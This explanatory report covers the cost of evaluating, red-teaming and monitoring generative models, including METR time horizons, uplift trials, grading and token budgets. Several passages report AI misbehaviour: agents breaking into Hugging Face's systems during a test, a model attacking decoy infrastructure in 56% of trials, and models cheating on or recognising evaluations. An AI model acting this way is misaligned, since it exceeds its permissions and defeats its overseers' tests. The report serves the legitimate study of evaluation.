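# What evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring of generative models require in people, infrastructure and money

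## What has to be paid for when a generative model is released?

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from very large collections of examples to produce text, images, code or other material. Its developer is the company or group that trains it and decides on its release. Releasing a model means letting people outside the developer use it or obtain some part of it. A release requires somebody to find out what the model can do, try to break its protections, watch how people use it and track the harm it causes. How much work this takes, and who can do it, depends first on the kind of release.

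### Levels of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 by how much of each one outsiders could reach. Irene Solaiman wrote the paper at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download and that also funded the research. A release in this sense can include more than the model. Test results and descriptions of the training data help outsiders judge the risks, while training code and settings help them build a copy. The paper gives six levels of access:

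- Fully closed: only people inside the developer can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen is one of Solaiman's examples.
- Gradual or staged: the developer opens access step by step and studies the risks in between. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
- Hosted: the developer runs the model on its own servers, and people type into a web page or chat window.
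- Cloud or API: outside programmers connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), and can sometimes adapt it. OpenAI's GPT-3 first came out this way.
- Downloadable: outsiders can copy the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and run them on their own machines. The developer keeps something else back, such as the training data.
- Fully open: weights, data, code and documentation are all public, as with BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together.

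According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), people usually call a release at either of the last two levels open-source if anyone may download the files.

A developer can also vet the users of hosted, API and downloadable models. Vetting works fairly well when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where staff can cut a user off, and much less well once the files are on other people's machines. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

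Developers now mix these levels. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.2 for general customers, and Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, for organisations that pass a verification programme (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training, a filter or an account ban. Developers still largely choose the level themselves, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes of release gradients in general. But governments have begun to influence that choice. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first showed GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities.

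The level of access also determines who pays to run the model. At the hosted and API levels, the developer pays for the servers and can see the traffic. When people download the model, they pay to run it themselves, and the developer can no longer see how they use it.

### From the last checkpoint to the first month

A hypothetical developer has just finished training a model that can chat, write code and operate other software. The developer has the final checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and hopes to release the model to the public in six weeks.

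Work starts before release with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Researchers at the company choose existing tests and write new ones, engineers run the model through them on banks of processors, and specialists in biology or network security grade the answers that a program cannot. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic recommends this pairing of measurement researchers with subject experts.

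The amount of evaluation work can grow during testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so its staff built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both.

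By the third week, the imagined company has fitted its safeguards and wants outsiders to attack them. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can fix or weigh the failures before they do harm. For this external red-teaming, the company might invite a few academics or hire a firm such as Gray Swan (2026), which claims a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers and tests models privately for developers. The attackers report which attacks worked, the company's engineers fix the weaknesses, and the attackers try again. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, treat this cycle as ordinary safety engineering and add that it should continue after the product reaches the market.

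Outsiders see only part of this. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

In week five the managers read the results and decide whether to release the model, and with which safeguards. They may release it to a limited group first. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers before anyone else. In November 2026 Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, after pre-release testing with the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

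The public gets access to the model in week six, and the developer begins monitoring how people use it and how it behaves, to detect misuse, faults and new risks. Programs called classifiers do most of this post-deployment monitoring by scoring requests and replies. The developer's analysts investigate what the classifiers flag and close accounts where they find abuse. For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it operates tools for outside users, and these can halt a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the computing cost of this "significant" but gives no figure. OpenAI also warns that the checks will sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work.

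Incident reporting means recording harms and near misses and passing them to people who can investigate and act. Three weeks after launch, a customer of the imagined company complains that the model deleted files it should not have touched. A support worker logs the complaint, a safety engineer tries to reproduce the fault, and a manager decides whether to tell other developers or a public authority. The customer or a journalist can also publish an account of the incident without going through the company.

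A well-investigated incident can turn into a new evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then planted decoy targets around the hardest tasks from that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the decoys in 56% of trials when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra did so in none. These are OpenAI's own figures from a simulation, so they are modest evidence of how Astra behaves in the field. The episode is better evidence that the four activities inform one another, and that a developer that spends too little on investigating incidents will have worse tests the next time.

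### The investments Solaiman called for in 2023

The last main part of Solaiman's paper, "Necessary Investments for Responsible Release," has six headings: accessible interfaces, closing resource gaps, technical and ethics training, expert foresight, multidisciplinary discourse, and enforcement. Most of them concern what people outside a developer would need in order to do useful work on its models.

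Developers would have to build demos that people without programming skills and people with disabilities can use. Solaiman also wanted developers to fund outside research through grants, with protection for findings the developer might dislike. Subject experts, in Solaiman's view, should start work while the risks in their fields are still low, because detection and mitigation tend to lag behind capabilities. The paper's example is research on extremist text, which began with GPT-2 and GPT-3 and found GPT-3 considerably more dangerous.

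Solaiman asked public funders for national and international investment in research capacity, including computing clusters for small groups. Universities were asked to teach ethics in computer science courses and to teach social scientists enough about the technology to examine it. Solaiman also wanted governments to require documentation, to require audits for high-risk releases, and to fund the development of more evaluations. Solaiman also proposed a new third-party body to bring the disciplines together, but did not say who would set it up or keep it going.

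The paper does not price any of the six items. Monitoring has no heading of its own among them, although an earlier part of the paper lists logging user inputs as an available safety control. The list is best read as a statement of who lacks what. It cannot serve as a budget, and it gives no way to choose between a better demo and a computing cluster if there is money for only one.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives rough figures for one part of the resource gap. Before a research group could test Llama 3.1 405B, a large downloadable model from Meta, on its own premises, it had to buy at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total. Running the model at its original numerical precision and with the longest inputs it accepts took 12 processors, or $300,000. Servers, electricity and maintenance cost extra. These are early-2025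 approximations for buying the hardware. Hardware prices change a lot, and renting is often easier.

Solaiman could cite Meta's Galactica as an example when discussing accessible interfaces. Galactica was a language model for science whose training data included 48 million papers. Meta put a public demo online in November 2022 and took it down after three days.

Meta's researchers tested Galactica before releasing it. The accompanying paper, *Galactica* (2022), reports that they generated 25 continuations for each of 5,000 prompts from a standard toxicity benchmark, and that the model produced markedly less toxic text than the models they compared it with. It also beat other published language models on a benchmark of truthful answers. After the demo opened to the public, academics who tried it on their own fields found that it used the right vocabulary but got the details wrong, for instance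 by mixing up related algorithms, as they wrote in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Other users got it to produce hate speech, or found that it blocked politically tinged queries.

The benchmark scores may well have been correct, but they measured toxicity and truthfulness on fixed sets of prompts. Meta could not learn from them whether specialists would accept what the model wrote about their fields. Thousands of people with different knowledge and motives tested this in days.

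It is less clear what the episode shows about the model itself. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, argued a year later in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica invented facts less often than other models did, and that people had expected a product when Meta was offering research. ChatGPT, released two weeks after Galactica was withdrawn, had the same weakness but stayed online. Pineau did regret how Meta had handled the launch. It had published no guide to responsible use, and she said she would now "manage the release". The case supports Solaiman's claim that wide probing finds flaws quickly. It is a poor argument for leaving the probing until launch day, because although Meta paid the probers nothing, it learned of the flaws in public, and the code stayed available after the demo was withdrawn.

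### People, infrastructure and money

Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring require people, infrastructure and money. They take the time and skill of people such as the researchers who write tests, the virologists who mark them and the analysts who work night shifts. The infrastructure consists of processors, sealed-off test environments, logging systems and reporting channels. The money pays for the staff and infrastructure, along with fees, prizes and grants.

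It makes sense to count money separately from the people and infrastructure it buys. A developer with a large budget can still fail to find the right specialist in the six weeks before a launch, and a lot of the work never appears in developers' budgets, so adding up only what they spend underestimates the total. Galactica's critics, for example, were unpaid, and Gray Swan itself pays for its public evaluations, though not for the private ones it carries out for developers.

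Costs also divide into one-off and recurring. If a test costs *B* to build and *R* to run on one model, and stays useful for *n* models, the cost per model is *B*/*n* + *R*. The building cost per model therefore falls the longer a test stays useful. Once Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench and contamination was in question, OpenAI could learn little more from that test and had to pay building costs again.

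| Activity | One-off costs | Recurring costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | Writing tasks and scoring rules | Computing time and expert marking for each model |
| External red-teaming | Contracts and secure access | New attacks on each model, and repeats of old ones |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Building classifiers and logs | Computing for each request, and analysts' time |
| Incident reporting | A form, a database, rules on what counts | Sorting and investigating each report |

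The recurring costs grow in different ways. Evaluation and red-teaming recur with each new model, and the cost of red-teaming tends to rise as known jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a safeguard) accumulate. OpenAI, for example, checks every launch against jailbreaks from earlier rounds as well as looking for new ones. Monitoring costs grow with the number of requests, whether or not a new model is released. Incident reporting costs grow with the number of reports, which nobody can set in advance.

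The pace of releases matters a great deal to these costs. According to TecAdmin's list, four developers released eight models between 9 and 18 November 2026. One was GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

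## What does it take to build a valid pre-release test?

A test of a model is valid if its score is good evidence about the harm that worries the testers. Building one involves choosing a harm, turning it into tasks, having experts write and check them, measuring how well people do on them, building a grader, keeping the answers secret and replacing the test once models become too capable for it. The cost of these steps is *B* in the formula above, and much of it pays for specialists' time.

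### From a harm to a set of tasks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) addresses the worry that a chatbot could help a beginner build a virus from its known genetic sequence. Having beginners make a dangerous virus would itself be hazardous, so the researchers set five stand-in laboratory tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus that gene therapists use as a carrier, and measuring RNA. Someone who knows virology has to judge how closely such tasks resemble the real process, because later spending can't fix the test if that judgement is wrong.

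METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, works on a different danger, that models might speed up the development of their successors, so its tasks come from software engineering and AI research. For either danger, this first step needs only a few people, but they must know the subject well. The cost of this step does not seem to have been published.

Writing the tasks takes many more hours. Experts proposed, vetted and edited METR's tasks over several rounds. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus called this process laborious and admirably careful, although he rejected the conclusions METR drew from the results. One task, which has a 3,000-word specification, is to build software that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice.

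Even tasks made this carefully needed repair. METR published results from its first suite of 170 tasks in March 2025. By the following January, when it released *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had removed 15 of those tasks and changed 53, together two-fifths of the original suite, and added 73 others, for a total of 228. In some cases METR revised only its estimate of how long a person would take. In most of the others, the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or a model could easily collect the points without doing the work (reward hacking). A developer that writes a test in the few weeks before a launch should probably expect a larger share of its tasks to need repair.

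### Measuring people

A developer cannot tell from the score alone whether a model that passes 60% of a set of tasks has done impressively. A human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, provides a comparison.

In METR's method, set out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the baseline is also the unit of measurement. METR establishes how long skilled people take over each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve on which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises:

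chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time, *β* sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) derives other horizons from the same curve. The 80% horizon, for instance, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of *h* if *β* is 1 and a sixteenth if *β* is 0.5. All these horizons depend on the human times. If the human times are all double their true values, every model's horizon is doubled too.

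In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the other 26. The number of such tasks had more than doubled from 14 in the 2025 suite, but the number with measured times had fallen from 6 to 5.

METR has collected a much fuller human baseline for RE-Bench, its 2024 test of AI research engineering. RE-Bench has seven environments, each a research problem with one to six H100 processors and an eight-hour limit. Experts made 71 attempts, about ten per environment, with the same time and processors as the AI agents, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

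Few long tasks have baselines like this, probably because of the expense. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed skilled work costs $150 an hour for a later study. The table applies that rate to four baselines. The resulting costs are illustrative and don't come from METR's accounts.

| Baseline | Expert hours | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the payments task, at the average time of 23 h 37 min | 24 | $3,500 |
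| RE-Bench, 71 attempts of up to 8 hours | 568 | $85,000 |
| Three attempts at each of METR's 26 unmeasured long tasks, at 8 hours each | 624 | $94,000 |
| One attempt at a task of a working month | 167 | $25,000 |

The third figure is a minimum, because many of those tasks would take longer than eight hours. None of the four figures covers recruiting the experts, supervising them or writing the tasks. The processors would cost little by comparison, at most $8,500 for all 71 RE-Bench attempts at Hugging Face's assumed price of $2.50 an hour for an H100.

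Test builders also have to decide whose time to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that a model's horizon can differ by a large factor depending on who supplies the times. According to a review of the paper, METR paid its participants extra for speed or success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the participants were a very small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers.

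ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried to estimate how much this matters. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task, leaves out those who failed, and treats the result as exact. Counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The source is a pseudonymous blog post with mostly AI-written code, so the exact figures are provisional, but the pattern is plausible because an error that affects all the human times alike shifts every model's horizon together and leaves the trend alone. A developer deciding whether a particular model is too capable to release needs the horizon itself, which is less certain than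 the trend.

METR has also tried using an existing record of human work. The study behind the $150 rate used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had made 82 documented improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. Using the existing record costs far less than hiring people to repeat the work, but METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and two interviews and a model's estimate do little to reduce that uncertainty.

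### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people by comparing those who work with it and those who work without it. The model's own score does not show this. Hong and colleagues ran an uplift study in a laboratory, and they describe it as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

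The trial required a laboratory at biosafety level 2, which is equipped for moderately hazardous agents. The organisers stocked it with irrelevant reagents as well as the right ones, so that participants had to work out what to ask for. They gave everyone safety training and four hours of practice with chatbots. They supplied laptops with email and messaging blocked, and also blocked chatbots for the internet group. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model. The models ran without their safety classifiers, presumably by arrangement with the developers.

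The trial's cost does not appear to be public. If every participant had attended every session, they would have spent 23,868 hours in total. Paying them would then have cost about $239,000 for every $10 in the hourly rate, excluding staff, reagents and the laboratory.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut a beginner's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half.

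A rough calculation gives the size of trial that would have settled more. Suppose that models really doubled the success rate, from *p*₁ = 6.6% to *p*₂ = 13.2%. The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The answer is about 320 per group, so the trial would have needed more than four times as many people to have a good chance of noticing a doubling.

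Measuring smaller steps costs less than recruiting more people. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model users also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised success about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it is better treated as a reason for a larger trial than as a finding.

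The models of the time already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so a developer with only those scores might well have expected a bigger effect. In the laboratory, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Skilled users might have got better results from the same models. Elicitation is the effort put into tools, prompts and computing time to get a model's best performance in a test. Here it consisted of four hours of training and whatever the participants worked out for themselves.

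Such a trial is also too slow to inform a launch decision. The sessions alone take eight weeks, and the imagined developer in the previous section has only six before release. Hong and colleagues' paper is dated February 2026, half a year after the last session and the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. By the time a full trial is published, developers will nearly always have replaced the models it tested.

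### Graders and secret answers

A program that checks answers costs very little per answer, but it restricts what testers can ask. Witkin quotes METR as saying that automatic scoring limits how open-ended its tasks can be and how much they call for value judgements. Its tasks also involve no other agents and seldom punish mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks in general favour clear-cut tasks for this reason. He compares METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and concludes that models manage much shorter tasks in real work. Real work differs from METR's tasks in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grader. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a ten-hour horizon can do ten hours of an engineer's ordinary work.

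More open-ended tasks need more elaborate grading. PaperBench, which tests whether models can replicate 20 published research papers, has a marking scheme with 8,316 criteria, an average of more than 400 per paper. Someone with a researcher's training has to write and check these criteria before any program can apply them.

Errors still get into published benchmarks. According to Hugging Face, an agent could originally pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, by doing nothing. Mistakes can also lower scores. On two of the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, faults in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs, so some of the failures may have had little to do with the models. The leaderboard's team found such problems by reading logs of the agents' actions, and later paused evaluations of new models to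 work on reliability. A budget for a grader should therefore include people to read logs, because otherwise a developer may mistake a broken environment for a safe model.

The scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps, can also change the score. In January 2026, METR switched its testing system from Vivaria, which its staff had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. METR ran five models on both systems, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on Vivaria. GPT-4o's horizon was 9 minutes on Vivaria and 6 on Inspect. A free framework like Inspect saves a new tester from building one, but somebody still has to check that it measures the model's full ability.

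OpenAI suspected contamination with ExploitBench. The usual protection against this is a holdout, a set of tasks that the test's makers never publish. Hugging Face describes a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no holdout and five had an unsuitable one. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished, which protects the scores but means that outsiders have to take the quality of those tasks largely on trust.

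Evaluators may have to buy the secret answers for a cybersecurity test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that a client had asked EquiStamp, which evaluates models for others, for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws (zero-days) on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company told him that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

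OpenAI's second test for GPT-6 Astra used 20 software flaws that were already public. Twenty secret flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million at Canal's prices. They would also be hard to reuse, because each flaw stops being useful for the test once the software's maker learns of it and fixes it. Until then, a tester that doesn't report the flaw leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. Canal's figures are one evaluator's account of a price, not a record of a purchase, but they suggest that secret material could cost far more than writing the test.

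### When models outgrow the test

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it cannot do to locate the model's limit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR staff urged people not to rely on the estimate.

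Evaluators need to build harder tasks as models advance. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of its original tasks had taken its contractors eight hours or less, so it had to make new ones. By May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite.

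On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which lists 11 contributors. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, which is understandable because a single attempt at a month-long task would cost about $25,000 at the rate used above. As a result, the longest tasks have the least evidence about how long people take to finish them.

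Some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This affects the cost of testing, because a model that could design good tests would relieve the shortage of people who can. For now, developers can have models write code for a test, but they still need experienced people to decide what the test should measure. METR's staff may have stricter standards than other testers, but that probably matters little given that they found none of the designs useful.

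### When models cheat or recognise the test

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on their evaluations and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them. Money can pay for staff to read the records of each attempt, close the loopholes they find and rerun the test. This helps only up to a point, because a more capable model may find loopholes that its testers did not think of. Each repair also makes the new scores slightly less comparable with the old ones.

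Testers also have to decide how to score an attempt in which the model cheated. Counting it as a failure may hide a skill the model has, counting it as a success may credit the model with a skill it lacks, and leaving it out loses part of the test. None of these choices shows how the model would have done without cheating.

A test suite can take a lot of work to build and still give an unsettled result. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The lowest would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest would mean it could complete half of the tasks that take a person more than six 40-hour weeks. The two higher estimates are far above the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and a manager could have used them to defend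 almost any release decision.

Test recognition is harder to deal with because it may not show in the score. Chan argues that evaluators must then guess how a model that detects it is being watched would behave when it is not. More tasks of the same kind would not help if the model recognises those too. More realistic tests might help, although testers could never be sure they were realistic enough. GPT-6 Astra attacked nothing in the decoy trial, but a model that recognised the decoys could have produced the same result.

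## What does it cost to run the tests?

Once a test exists, somebody has to run it on each new model. This is the recurring cost *R* in the formula for the cost per model. For a test that a model takes through its API, it comes to

*R* = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + staff time

Developers charge outsiders per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they charge more for the tokens it writes. An agent usually rereads the history of its work at every step, so a long task can use millions of tokens even if the final answer is short. A developer that tests its own model pays for processors and electricity instead of the list price, so its costs are probably lower than the ones below.

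### Two worked prices

In PaperBench, an agent has up to 12 hours to replicate each of the 20 papers. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, estimated that one attempt by OpenAI's o1 used $400 of tokens on average. A second model, o3-mini, graded each attempt for $66. One attempt at every paper therefore cost

20 × $400 + 20 × $66 = $8,000 + $1,320 = $9,320

The researchers made three attempts per paper in their main experiment, which at these prices would come to about $28,000 for a single model.

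Grading cost this much because the judge marked every criterion separately, reading about 50 million tokens per attempt. Using o1 as the judge cost $830 per attempt, and it agreed with human markers only slightly more often than o3-mini (0.84 against 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Human experts needed tens of hours to grade each attempt. At the $150 an hour used earlier for skilled work, 20 hours would cost $3,000, or $60,000 for all 20 papers, more than six times the price of the whole automated run.

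Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Their 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total, an average of $1.84 each, and used about 115,000 tokens per attempt. Costs varied widely by benchmark. Running a model on the cheapest one cost $13 on average, while the most expensive, a set of web-browsing tasks called Online Mind2Web, cost more than $450. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half the cost of all the other runs combined.

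The choice of scaffold also affects the cost. On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and scored two percentage points higher.

All these prices are for models that developers have since replaced. The PaperBench figures use OpenAI's prices from March 2025, and the leaderboard figures use prices from 24 September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Prices can fall quickly, and by then OpenAI had already cut o3's launch price by 80%. But evaluators now let agents work for longer, so a lower price per token doesn't necessarily make a test cheaper.

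Tests in which an agent trains models also need processor time. Hugging Face calculates the cost for MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions with 24 hours for each. One pass takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, which costs about $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. With o1-preview's tokens included, the total was roughly $5,500.

Staff time is harder to price because evaluators can choose how many transcripts to read. Spending five minutes on each of the leaderboard's 21,730 attempts would take about 1,800 hours and cost $272,000 at $150 an hour, nearly seven times as much as the tokens. Kapoor and colleagues instead used Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for particular behaviour. They applied it to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and checked a sample of its findings by hand. It found agents that had looked up the answers online and others that had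 booked flights with the wrong credit card. On a fourth benchmark, it showed that the scaffold's prompt contained some of the test examples, so the team had to discard results they had already paid for. Reading a few transcripts before the full run might have saved that money.

### How many tasks, and how many attempts?

A score on 50 tasks is an estimate of how well the model would do on all the similar tasks that the test's authors could have written. If the model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of that estimate is

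√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a model with a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 7 percentage points on 50 tasks and 2.5 points on 400. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so a model that scores 50% on 50 tasks could have a true success rate from 36% to 64%. SWE-bench Verified Mini, one of the leaderboard's coding tests, has 50 tasks.

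The formula is misleading when a model never succeeds, because it gives an error of zero. A model that fails all of 50 independent attempts could have a success rate of almost 6%, since a model with that rate would fail all 50 about one time in twenty. This matters a lot for dangerous abilities, where a single success may be what the testers are looking for.

Repeating each task is a tempting way to get more data, since it saves writing new ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why it helps only up to a point. A score varies partly because the test happens to contain these tasks and not others, and partly because a model may pass a task once and fail it the next time. With *K* attempts per task, the standard error becomes

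√((*V*₁ + *V*₂/*K*)/*n*)

where *V*₁ is the variance between tasks and *V*₂ is the variance between attempts at the same task. Repeats reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, which makes *V*₁ 1/12 and *V*₂ 1/6. The table applies these values to several designs.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Attempts in all | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
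| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.1 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

With 400 attempts, a test of 400 tasks run once each is nearly twice as precise as a test of 50 tasks run eight times each, and more repeats would never make the smaller test as precise.

Evaluators need to run a test several times to find out how reliable a model is. Hugging Face cites a case on the customer-service test τ-bench in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

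Comparing two models takes more tasks than most agent tests have. Miller calculates that about 1,000 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The calculation seems to contain an error, since its stated assumptions give about 730. Those assumptions also leave out variation between attempts. With one pass-or-fail attempt per task, the same method gives about 3,600 tasks.

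The tasks also have to be independent. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. This weakens Starace and colleagues' argument that PaperBench's 20 papers are less of a limitation than they seem because the marking schemes contain thousands of criteria. An agent that misunderstands a paper will fail many of that paper's criteria together.

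Adding tasks does not reduce errors that come from the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, with 1 as full agreement. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing research, but 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, although the second figure is very uncertain. An evaluator who wants to know which model is more capable may therefore have to run everything with two or three scaffolds, which raises the cost accordingly.

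### Token budgets

Evaluators limit the tokens, steps or time an agent may use, because an agent that gets stuck could otherwise run up costs indefinitely. For years the limit made little difference, since most models stopped making progress early. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true of the newest models. UK AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private cybersecurity tasks with much higher limits. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

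In these tests, each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the one before. A single attempt still cost only about $10 on average, and always less than $60. At that average, running a suite of 71 such tasks five times would cost around $3,600 per model.

With a low token limit, testers can't tell whether an agent lacks an ability or ran out of tokens. The problem is worst for long tasks because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026). An hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. No model completed the institute's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On the institute's shorter cybersecurity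 tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated 80% time horizon (the length of task they complete 80% of the time, measured in human working time) from about 2 hours to about 14.

Low limits can also make progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the year's releases, the trend in these horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

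However, raising every limit would waste money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the research behind much of the second UK AISI report, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table compares the usual limits with the higher ones used in the study.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit | Average gain |
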